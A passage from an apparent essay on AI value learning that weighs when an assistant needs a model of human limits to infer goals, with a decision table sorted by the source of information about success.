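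Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as grocery shopping or travel planning, where people usually know how to trade price against quality. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose standards that fit its role, such as admitting uncertainty about what someone wants, leaving hard choices to that person and refusing to harm others. An assistant that meets these standards has less need to infer a complete reward function. It may still need a model of human limits, because even if it respects a user's choices, it must decide whether to tell the chess player about the trap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that structured models of human decisions could help an assistant estimate a user's goals, but add that such models may be unnecessary.

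### A rule for deciding

Whether to model human limits depends on where the system gets its information about what counts as success. A designer can go down the table and stop at the first row that describes the task.

| Source of information | Model of human limits? | Evidence for this answer | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, and the system only has to match it | No | Imitation predicted drivers and pedestrians best | Whether copied mistakes are acceptable |
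| Rules or a program that decides success | No | The Generals.io agent beat the best players with a win-or-lose signal | Whether the written goal says what people mean |
| Judgments of results that people can check | Usually not | T-REX tolerated many wrong rankings | How many planted errors the judges catch |
| Judgments of results that people can't check well | Yes, of the judges, unless better support fixes the problem | Uneven attention can reverse a ranking | Whether judges give the same answers with more time |
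| Behaviour recorded from people with known goals | No explicit one | Supervised reward inference worked from gestures alone | Whether new users and situations resemble the recorded ones |
| A person's own choices, which the system should improve on | Yes | The two readings of the chess blunder lead to opposite advice | Whether several plausible models give the same advice |

Christiano's argument holds in full in the last row. Simulations by Chan and colleagues showed that using the wrong model of a person can be worse than making no inference at all, so a designer who can't test the model in this case should let the system ask before it acts. If the person's values conflict in a way that more thought would not resolve, a better planner won't help, and the decision should stay with her.

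Many tasks span several rows, and a designer can split them into parts. For example, an assistant needs a model of human limits to interpret the woman's renewal of the same health plan every January, but not to compare plan prices.
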